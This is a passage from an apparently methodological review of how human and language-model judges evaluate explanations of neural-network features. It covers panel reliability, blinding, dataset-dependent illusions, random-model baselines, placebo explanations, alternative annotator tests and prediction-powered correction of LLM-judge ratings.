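The result is encouraging, but the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 97%, and adding experts would not make up for having only 30 passages. The features also came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so results for typical features might be worse. The 90% is the accuracy of a panel. Five experts who were each right only 75% of the time, with independent errors, would also be right about 90% of the time by majority vote. A single doctor using these explanations might therefore make many more mistakes than the panel did.

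Even on a small panel, experts can differ in experience. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) used four pathologists, only one of them board-certified, to label real and AI-generated images of tissue. The researchers sensibly treated agreement as a sign that the pathologists saw the same patterns, not as validation of the model.

Specialists' time limits how many explanations they can check. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a protein model with 16,384 features, all labelled by GPT-5. At one minute per feature, a biologist would need 273 hours, or almost seven working weeks, to check the labels.

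Researchers can sometimes use knowledge that experts have already written down. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares features with Swiss-Prot, a database whose records include which parts of a protein have known functions. The comparison covers about 31 million amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, far more than any panel could read. For the larger of two protein models, 233 of 476 biological concepts had a matching feature.

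A feature counted as a match if its F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity, was above 0.5. Matching features against a database can't identify a concept that nobody has entered in it, so it would make sense for biologists to examine the features that match no entry, along with a sample of the matches.

### Authors as judges

Researchers often judge their own features, as Bricken's team and Paulo and Belrose did. In the study by Benoit and colleagues, three of the six experts who read the 1987 and 1997 manifestos were also co-authors. Authors are convenient judges because they understand the task and are willing to spend time on it. But they usually want a particular result, and may judge unclear cases in its favor without noticing.

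Blinding can remove part of this bias, because authors can't consciously favour their own method if they don't know which explanations it produced. They may still recognise its explanations, for instance because they are longer. Researchers can check for this by asking judges to guess which method produced each explanation. If two methods are equally common, 59 right guesses out of 100 would be unlikely by chance and would suggest that the blinding had failed.

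Hiding the method does not prevent general leniency. Even with perfect blinding, an author who judges every feature generously helps a paper's case that its features are interpretable. One safeguard is to mix in explanations that belong to other features and count how many the author accepts. Blinding also cannot correct choices the authors made earlier, such as which features to include and what counts as a pass.

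Judges can also be blind to each other's answers. Elmore and colleagues kept their three specialists from seeing earlier diagnoses or each other's before the discussion. This stops judges from copying each other, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

Benoit and colleagues tested whether knowing the source of a sentence affects how experts rate it. Their experts first rated each manifesto's sentences in order, and about a year later rated them in random order without knowing which manifesto they came from. The positions from the two rounds correlated at 0.98, so knowing the source seems to have made little difference. But a political scientist can often guess the party from a sentence, and the test did not compare authors with outsiders.

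To make that comparison, a team needs several outsiders to rate some of the same features as the author. In the earlier example of 500 ratings, judges' rates of yes answers had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so an author who says yes 15 points more often than one outsider might just be more lenient.

An author's stake matters less in a test with right answers, because wanting to be right doesn't help the author find them. The author still shouldn't have seen the features before. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised when participants chose the right image, and didn't know how the participants had done it. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, but authors may also be poor judges of what other people can see in a feature.

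### Choosing and reporting the judges

If the claim is that a certain group of people can understand the features, the judges should come from that group, whether or not they are experts. If the claim is that the explanations are correct, the judges need to know the subject well enough to tell the concept from its closest alternatives. Interpretability experts can help find those alternatives and write the instructions, but they don't have to do the rating.

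A pilot can show whether lay people know enough to judge the explanations. The team gives about ten lay people and three subject experts the same explanations and inputs, asks them to predict which inputs activate the feature, and compares their answers with the feature's actual activity. It calculates the accuracy of lay panels of three, five and ten. If accuracy approaches the experts' as the panels grow, the team can use lay judges. If it levels off well below the experts', the team needs experts. The pilot should have at least 100 inputs, so that an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points or less.

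Some features in an autoencoder may need expert judges while others don't. A team could use lay judges for features about cooking or football and save its experts for features about medicine or law, giving some of these to more than one expert.

The paper should report results separately for lay people and experts, with the number of judges in each group, their qualifications, how well they agreed, and whether any were authors. Suppose 20 lay people give a medical explanation an average of 70 out of 100 and three doctors give it an average of 40. The average of all 23 ratings is 66, which hides the doctors' low opinion of the explanation.

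## Can judges agree and still be wrong?

Suppose ten judges each read the 20 texts on which a feature is most active, and all ten describe it as "legal language". But the feature is also weakly active on insurance letters, sermons and assembly instructions, which the judges never saw, so they have all missed most of what it responds to.

Reliability sets an upper limit on validity:

$$V = q\sqrt{R}$$

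Here $V$ is the panel's validity, the correlation between its scores and the truth. $R$ is the panel's reliability, and $q$ is the correlation between the truth and the average score that unlimited judges from the same pool would give. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, a panel with a reliability of 0.49 can't have a validity above 0.7. But a high $R$ doesn't guarantee a high validity, because $q$ can be low or even zero. In the earlier example of judges who share errors, $q$ was 0.83, so no panel from that pool, however large, could have a validity above 0.83.

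Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a similar distinction for explanations of a model's decisions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. A larger panel measures plausibility more precisely. Shared errors can come from the judges' training, the texts, the dataset or the model itself.

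### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose the model reads 10,000 texts, of which 300 are legal. The feature is active on 400 texts, and 150 of those are legal, including the 20 on which it is most active. The ten judges each read those 20 texts, and all 200 ratings confirm "legal language". But the explanation's specificity is only 150/400, or 37.5%, and its sensitivity is 150/300, or 50%. A single judge who read 20 texts drawn at random from the 400 would find only about seven or eight legal ones and see that the explanation was wrong.

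In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that asking people whether a phrase fits the inputs that most activate a neuron measures only specificity (which they call recall). The table applies this to their neuron that responds to cats and dogs, using six animal pictures, including two of dogs and one of a cat. Overlap in the table is the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

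| Explanation | Specificity | Sensitivity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Judges who see only the three active pictures would give "animal" the same perfect score as "pet".

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 ways of scoring explanations by damaging correct ones and checking whether the score fell. In the missing labels test, they removed the concept's label from a random half of the inputs that had it, making the concept too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added the label to random inputs until it was twice as common, making the concept too broad. A method passed if the score fell for more than 90% of neurons, both real and simulated. Only five methods passed, including correlation and the overlap measure in the table. The score based on the most active inputs did not fall for any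 neuron in the extra labels test.

Forced-choice tests have a milder form of the same problem. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the image test by Zimmermann and colleagues as close to AUC, which is roughly the chance of telling an active input from an inactive one. Adding extra labels lowered AUC for only 59% of the real neurons.

Adding a few random texts to the strongest ones doesn't solve the problem either. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated correlations from 25 highly active inputs and 25 random ones, the score fell for only 60% of real neurons in the extra labels test. Most concepts are too rare for such a small random sample. In our example, 25 random texts would include fewer than one legal text on average, so they would rarely include one on which the feature is inactive.

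Even the texts that activate a neuron fairly strongly can contain several unrelated patterns. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) re-examined a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL that earlier work had called "possibly monosemantic". Their program collected 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the neuron's activity, sorted them into five groups by meaning, and had a language model describe each group. One description was about quantities and time periods, and another about indefinite articles. In a separate check, descriptions fitted less well at lower levels of activity.

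### Patterns that depend on the dataset

The choice of dataset can also suggest a false pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activate individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it was most active on events introduced by a date, and in novels, on characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear explanation that failed on the other two. Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

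Pairs of annotators also looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained those that most activated a random direction in BERT's internal space, and some contained random sentences. The annotators knew the dataset, but not whether the sentences had been chosen for high activation or at random.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
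|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Most active for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Fleiss' kappa across the 87 sets was about 0.48, so the annotators agreed moderately well about which sets had a pattern. They were probably right, because the sentences that produced high activations did have things in common. But patterns were no more common for neurons than for random directions, so a clear pattern, such as the "legalese" that annotators found in one Wikipedia set, was not evidence that a neuron was special.

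*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that these results were reported without confidence intervals. The 95% interval for the difference between neurons and random directions extends about 20 percentage points either way, so neurons could have a moderate advantage that the study missed. Both differ from random sentences by far too much for chance to explain.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing sentences with similar meanings close together in its internal space. As a result, the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The pattern changes between datasets because each dataset occupies a different region. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One reported 23 patterns for 40 directions, and another reported 40 patterns for 25 directions.

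The study examined neurons in the last layer of an old model, so its percentages may not apply to sparse autoencoders, but its remedy is still sensible. A team that arrived at the explanation "legal language" by looking at news articles and government documents should check whether it also holds for novels and forum posts before recruiting more judges.

### Explanations that fail when tested

An explanation is a prediction, so researchers can look for inputs that would prove it wrong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues did this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) for explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 explanations with an automatic score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each neuron, they collected sentences with words that fit the explanation and sentences with words that activated the neuron.

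On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words that fit its explanation, and 50% of the words that activated it fit the explanation. The combined F1 score was 0.56. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The high automatic scores were based on only ten excerpts per neuron, five strongly active and five random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", then 99.5% of the time none of the five random excerpts will contain it, and ten human judges reading the same ten excerpts would miss the mistake too.

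The researchers also tested whether the model uses each neuron for the concept in its explanation. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced the values of selected neurons with the values they have when the year is 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, replacing the values of neurons whose explanations scored best for a concept changed the answer about as often as replacing the values of random neurons. Choosing neurons whose activity closely matched the concept worked much better.

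Despite this failure, the explanations may still be right about what activates the neurons. A neuron can respond to years without the model using it to calculate the next year, especially if hundreds of neurons contribute to the calculation. But judges who read texts that activate the neuron have evidence only that it responds to years, which is a different claim from saying that it represents years when the model calculates.

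In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the words each feature responds to most into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that the features were no longer active. No feature met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

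That definition is strict, because it requires a feature to ignore typical reasoning words and stay active when the wording changes. Still, "reasoning" would be a misleading name for a feature that mainly responds to the word "wait". We could test our feature the same way. If inserting "hereinafter" and "notwithstanding" into a cake recipe activates the feature, it probably responds to those words and not to legal meaning.

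### Features from untrained models

Autoencoders can find easily explained features even in a language model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random parameters. Another language model then explained 100 features from each autoencoder. The researchers scored each explanation by how well that model could use it to recognise the words that activate the feature.

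In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, particularly large ones. The scoring method could still detect nonsense, since scores fell to about chance when the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word.

A model with random parameters still turns the same word into the same starting values every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. One feature from a random model was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". Features from the random models tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had good explanations.

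No people rated the features, so we don't know how human scores would compare. Judges would probably call many of the random models' features interpretable, since a feature that is active only on "papers" is very easy to explain. They would be right, but their ratings would not be evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. The result doesn't show that explanations of features in trained models are wrong, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say they aren't claiming that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

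A team could mix features from a randomised copy of its model in with the features being judged, without telling the judges. If judges would accept 80% of features from the trained model and 70% from the copy, the team would need about 290 features from each to have 80% power to detect the difference, assuming that judges don't differ from one another in how they treat the two kinds. It would also help to ask judges how abstract each feature is, because a yes-or-no rating doesn't distinguish a feature for "papers" from a feature for broken promises.

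Tests on the model also need a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on ordinary language models but kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones, on a test of whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

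The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting point, which is a looser restriction than it sounds. In the main model's 2,304-dimensional space, it still allows a similarity of 0.6 to some learned direction, while two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With completely fixed directions, one type of autoencoder scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after normal training. So learning the directions improves the score, but a score of 0.6 is much less impressive given that random directions can reach it.

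*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar false findings for several other interpretability methods. It takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the case. If judges find the placebo just as helpful, the real explanation's content isn't what helped them.

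The position paper *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analyses 607 explainable AI papers that included user studies. It criticises most of the studies for shortcomings such as having no baseline or no placebo explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) also says very few studies use placebos, and *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) cites early evidence that placebos can satisfy users about as well as informative explanations.

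In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants classified how large a model's error was. They all saw the same technical information, and some also saw a written explanation, either for that case or, as a placebo, for a different one.

| Written explanation | Answers | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this case | 240 | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different case | 240 | 45.8% | 3.90 |

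Real explanations made participants more confident but not detectably more accurate. The placebo seemed to raise confidence too, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). If we treat the answers as independent, the difference in accuracy between real and placebo explanations has a 95% interval of about −7 to 11 percentage points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a smaller, useful one.

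Explanations borrowed from other features can reveal a lenient author, and they also work as placebos. Kopf and colleagues used shuffled descriptions as an automatic check, and these scored at about chance. With human judges, the acceptance rate for placebos can replace the guessing rate $g$ in the earlier formula for forced-choice tests. If judges accept 85% of real explanations and 30% of placebos, the corrected acceptance rate is (0.85 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 79%.

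The placebo shouldn't be too easy to reject. Judges can easily reject "baking instructions" for a page of contracts, but "formal writing" is a harder test because it fits the contracts too.

### When people's judgement is the evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human judgement at all to evaluate faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model works, so they can judge only whether the explanation sounds right.

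Jacovi and Goldberg also reject people's improved performance on a task as evidence that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model only when the explanation looked sensible, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's reasoning.

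Defenders of human studies reply that explanations are for people. Pičulin and colleagues argue that user studies are essential because explainable AI is supposed to meet society's needs, and that researchers rely too much on evaluation without users. If a paper claims that people can understand a feature, people's judgement is the evidence for that claim. This point also motivates *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025).

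An explanation can pass a test on the model without being understandable to people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one network describes a model's internal activity in words and another rebuilds the activity from the description. The two networks could develop a code that lets them rebuild the activity perfectly but that no human can read. Tests of faithfulness are also indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

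The defenders are right about claims that concern people, but "people understand this feature" is also a claim about the feature. Our ten judges all felt they understood the legal-language feature, and they were mistaken. Understanding a feature means being right about it, so the judges also need to predict when it is active, and the researchers need to check those predictions against the model.

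Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to people who rate the quality of an explanation. It hardly applies to people who only mark which texts contain legal language, because they are judging texts they can read. A computer can then compare their answers with the feature's activity.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What more judges would add |
|---|---|---|
| People see a common theme in the feature's examples | Judges' ratings, with random sets of texts for comparison | A more precise estimate |
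| People can predict when the feature is active | Judges' predictions, checked against its activity | A more precise estimate |
| The feature is active on legal texts and little else | Its activity on strong, weak and inactive texts from several datasets | More accurate labels for the texts |
| It responds to legal meaning, not to particular words | Its activity after researchers insert the words elsewhere or paraphrase legal texts | A check that the edited texts mean what they should |
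| The model uses it to write legal text | Changes in the output when researchers alter the feature, compared with random directions | More reliable ratings of the output |
| The model learned it during training | The same analysis on a randomised copy of the model | A more precise comparison, if judges rate both sets of features |

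## Can language models replace some of the judges?

Researchers can give most of the tasks described so far to a language model, called an LLM judge, instead of a person. An LLM judge can rate thousands of features overnight, so many interpretability studies now use people mainly to check its ratings on a small sample. That check must include enough people and features to justify relying on the model for the rest.

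### How model judges took over

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that later studies adapted. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4 some texts with a neuron's activity on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of that activity. They then gave GPT-4 only the explanation and further texts, and it predicted the neuron's activity on each token. An explanation's score was usually the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. According to OpenAI's summary, which covers all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

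Human contractors wrote explanations for comparison, and these were better than GPT-4's. The contractors also evaluated explanations, which mattered because GPT-4 both wrote and read them and so might have done well with wording that means little to a person. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, notes for a university class, that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. However, the model that predicted activity from explanations still performed worse than humans.

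People's preferences are weak evidence that a score is accurate. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.1 between GPT-4's scores and the results of their own tests. But they tested only high-scoring explanations, and any correlation is hard to detect over such a narrow range of scores.

LLM judges spread anyway because they are cheap. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in July 2024 that explaining and scoring 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. A person who spent one minute on each feature would need 25,000 hours. The group saved money by giving the judge simpler tasks. In detection, the judge decides whether a text activates the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees a text with some words marked and decides whether those words activate the feature.

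### The odd-one-out task with people and models

Paulo and Belrose made one of the more careful comparisons between an LLM judge and people. They did their odd-one-out task themselves on 56 features from four autoencoders trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. The four activating texts in each round came from the same tenth of the feature's activity range, so some rounds tested only weak activity. They randomized the order of the rounds to make it harder to carry what they learned about a feature from one round to the next.

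The human judges found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the top of the activity range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, did the same task. Its per-feature scores had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.91 based on 56 features.

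Claude was usually less accurate than the human judges. Paulo and Belrose welcome this, because it suggests that the model wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. But it also makes Claude's scores, despite the high correlation, better for ranking features than for estimating how many of them people can understand.

On a smaller set of 40 features, two people did the task, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the first person's and 0.69 with the second's. The first person was therefore a better substitute for the second than Claude was (p < 0.001 by Williams's test for the difference between 0.87 and 0.69). The approximate 95% intervals for these two correlations overlap (0.77 to 0.93 and 0.48 to 0.82), but Williams's test is the better comparison because it accounts for both correlations coming from the same features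 and sharing the second person's scores.

Some of the difference may come from which questions each judge answered. Each feature had only three to five rounds. With four rounds and a true accuracy of 65%, a feature's score has a standard error of 24 points. Two people would be unlikely to reach a correlation of 0.87 with so much noise unless they answered the same questions, so that an easy question raised both their scores. If Claude's scores also included other questions, Claude didn't have that advantage.

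The model's agreement with people also depends on the task it is given. On the 56 features, the human odd-one-out scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with the model's odd-one-out scores, but only 0.69 with its fuzzing scores and 0.50 with its detection scores. Poor explanations probably account for part of the drop, since the odd-one-out task doesn't use explanations. Still, checking an LLM judge on one task doesn't show that it can replace people on another.

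### A 97% match and a correlation of 0.74

*C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge features from several autoencoder designs and checked it against three annotators from the researchers' university. For each of 30 features, each annotator read activating texts, wrote an explanation, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature, for a total of 450 predictions per annotator. On average, 97.3% of the annotators' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's, but the correlation between the human and model scores was only 0.74.

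The match rate is calculated from single predictions, while the correlation is calculated from feature scores, each of which is the proportion of 15 predictions that were right. A mismatch rate of 2.7% is about 12 predictions out of 450. A text either activates the feature or doesn't, so when the annotator and the model differ, only one of them is right. Each mismatch changes the gap between their scores for that feature by 1/15, or 6.7 percentage points.

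If the 12 mismatches fall on 12 different features, the correlation is still about 0.98 when the features' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but it falls to about 0.75 when the standard deviation is only 6 points. The scores in this study were probably bunched that closely, because the average for each autoencoder design was between 88% and 92%, so a typical feature had only one or two wrong predictions.

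The match rate therefore somewhat supports using GPT-5-mini to estimate an average, but the correlation is a reason not to rank individual features by the model's scores. Small differences between averages are also doubtful. GPT-5-mini scored the new design at 92.4% and its closest rival at 92.1%. That gap of 0.3 percentage points is much smaller than the 2.7% of predictions on which people and the model differ. Jin and colleagues claim only that their design doesn't significantly affect interpretability.

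A high match rate can also mean that the task is easy. In *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024), people and language models read explanations of an AI system's answers about tables and predicted those answers. The people and the models agreed up to 90.59% of the time. Two judges who are each right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and whose errors are independent, would agree 90.5% of the time.

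The three annotators' correlations with GPT-5-mini were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86. Jin and colleagues don't report how well the annotators agreed with one another, so we can't tell whether the model differs from them more than they differ from each other.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a statistical test that makes this comparison. It works as follows:

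1. At least three people and the model rate the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.
2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they measure how well the model's rating matches the remaining people's ratings, and how well the set-aside person's rating matches them.
3. They calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
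4. They test whether $\rho^f$ is greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. They repeat this for each person and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

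The test in step 4 is a t-test on the difference $d$ for each item, which is 1 if the person does better, −1 if the model does better and 0 for a tie:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of items. Suppose three skilled judges rate 100 explanations. When the researchers set one judge aside, the model does better on 11 explanations, the judge does better on 15, and they tie on 74. Then $\bar{d}$ is 0.04, $s$ is 0.51 and $t$ is −2.15, which gives a p-value of 0.017. The model passes if the result is the same for a second judge, because winning against two of the three judges requires both p-values to be below about 0.018.

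The model passes even though it did slightly worse than the judge, because the allowance of 0.15 outweighs the difference. It would fail with an allowance of 0.1, or with the same proportions on only 50 explanations. A paper that reports a pass should therefore state $\varepsilon$ and explain the choice. In Calderon and colleagues' data, models that passed with an allowance of 0.2 usually needed fewer than 100 items, while an allowance of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

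At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets, but success varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on colour but did poorly on shape. An LLM judge might likewise be good enough for features about particular words but poor for features about tone, so a team should include both kinds in its test.

The test is designed for studies where the same people rate every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *AltRA-Test* for studies that divide the items among many people. They repeatedly draw a random sample of items with three human ratings each, replace one of the three with the model's rating, and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if they can be confident that the replacement increases disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, by less than 10%. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, alpha must stay above 0.56 after the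 replacement.

About 100 items are often enough for this test as well. Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed very well on it (alpha of 0.90), so a team can't assume that a task is easy for a model just because people find it easy.

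### When people disagree

If human judges hardly agree, almost any model can replace one of them without making agreement worse. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass the test when alpha among the human judges was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. That is still far below the level at which Krippendorff would draw even tentative conclusions, so a pass at 0.2 is weak evidence that the ratings are good.

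People may also disagree because they belong to groups with different views. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators. A model that always sided with the larger group passed at high rates, while one that sided with the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues prove for their own test that when judges choose between categories, the best possible model always gives the majority's answer.

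Suppose six out of ten engineers find the legal-language feature coherent and four don't. A model that gives the majority's answer would rate it coherent. Replacing one engineer with the model hardly changes the panel's result, but replacing all ten hides the fact that 40% disagreed. A pass in Omar and colleagues' test is evidence for replacing one rating out of three, which is a much smaller change than replacing the whole panel.

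Agreement with two people is even weaker evidence. If 30% of a model's future users would interpret features differently from the rest, two randomly chosen people would both belong to the majority 49% of the time. Two colleagues from the same lab may both belong to it almost every time. A team would need nine randomly chosen people to have a 95% chance of including someone from that minority, or 14 people if the minority were 20%. The alternative annotator test also sets one person aside and uses the others as the standard. With two people, only one is left, so the test can't distinguish a common view from that person's quirks.

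Paulo and Belrose's two human judges therefore can't show whether Claude could replace a panel of engineers, doctors and lawyers. For such a panel, Omar and colleagues suggest testing the model separately in each group, with at least three ratings per item from that group. If researchers don't know the groups, they can require that the model changes agreement by no more than the margin in either direction. Increases are limited too because too much agreement may hide real differences between people.

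### Do different models make different mistakes?

Several language models may provide less variety than a human panel because models often learn from similar data. If their errors are correlated, adding more models helps less. The same is true of human judges.

Paulo and Belrose compared four of the larger language models available at the time. The models' odd-one-out scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with each other and at 0.77 to 0.84 with human scores. This gap is not good evidence that the models share errors that people don't, because the human scores were also noisier. People answered 10 to 20 questions per feature, while the models answered 100. If the features' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 24 points, correcting for this noise almost eliminates the gap, giving correlations of about 0.88 to 0.94 between models and 0.86 to 0.93 between models and people.

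Individual answers would be more informative. If two judges each choose a wrong text 35% of the time, and their errors are independent and random, they choose the same wrong text in 3% of rounds. The real rate will be higher because some wrong texts are more tempting than others. A team could compare this rate for pairs of models, pairs of people and mixed pairs. If two models choose the same wrong text much more often than a model and a person do, a second model adds little.

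Combining models or prompts has brought only modest gains so far. Calderon and colleagues found that a majority vote over several models and prompts did no better than a single model given four worked examples. In Omar and colleagues' study, the best of three prompts had a pass rate of 37%, and a vote over all three raised it to 41%. Voting usually helps more than this when the voters' errors are independent.

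A flaw in the test items can affect every model at once. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their explanations. In 91% of the activating texts, the most active token was exactly in the middle. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the explanation, was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over activating and non-activating texts. The LLM judges were right 83.8% of the time.

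Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and under a different assumption about the marks in non-activating texts, the rule's accuracy falls to 88.0% and its lead is no longer clear. The LLM judges rarely followed the rule in the few cases where it was wrong, so they probably weren't relying on it. But a score of 84% is hard to interpret if a judge can do as well without the explanation.

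Placebo explanations, taken from other features, are also a useful check on LLM judges. Chen tested an open model with them on texts cut at random points, so the most active token could be anywhere. The model's predictions correlated with the features' activity at 0.194 when given the right explanations and 0.019 when given shuffled ones. The model was therefore using the explanations, though its predictions were poor.

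### Correcting model ratings with a small human sample

A team can combine human and model ratings by having a language model rate every feature and people rate a random sample, then using the sample to estimate and remove the model's average error. Anastasios Angelopoulos and his colleagues published a general version of this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

Suppose an LLM judge finds 78% of 10,000 features interpretable, and people rate 200 of them, chosen at random.

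| | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 138 | 5 |
| Person says no | 23 | 34 |

In this sample, the model says yes to 80.5% of the features and people say yes to 71.5%, so the model is too generous by 9 points. The corrected estimate is 78% minus 9 points, or 69%. In general, if $\bar{m}_N$ is the model's average over all $N$ features, and $\bar{m}_n$ and $\bar{h}_n$ are the model's and people's averages over the $n$ features in the sample, the estimate and its standard error are

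$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{m}_N + (\bar{h}_n - \bar{m}_n), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_m^2}{N} + \frac{s_{h-m}^2}{n}}$$

where $s_m^2$ is the variance of the model's ratings and $s_{h-m}^2$ is the variance of the difference between the human and model ratings of a feature. These are 0.172 and 0.132 here, so the standard error is 2.6 points and the 95% interval runs from 64% to 74%.

The model's ratings alone would give an interval of 77% to 79%, which is very narrow but 9 points too high. The 200 human ratings alone would give a standard error of 3.2 points. Combining the two gives the same precision as roughly 300 human ratings, so using the model saves collecting about 100 more.

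A refinement by Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic gives the model's ratings less weight when they are less informative. If the model rates far more features than people do, and its ratings correlate with theirs at $\rho$, each human rating is worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ human ratings without the model.

| Correlation between model and human ratings | Value of each human rating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
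| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 |

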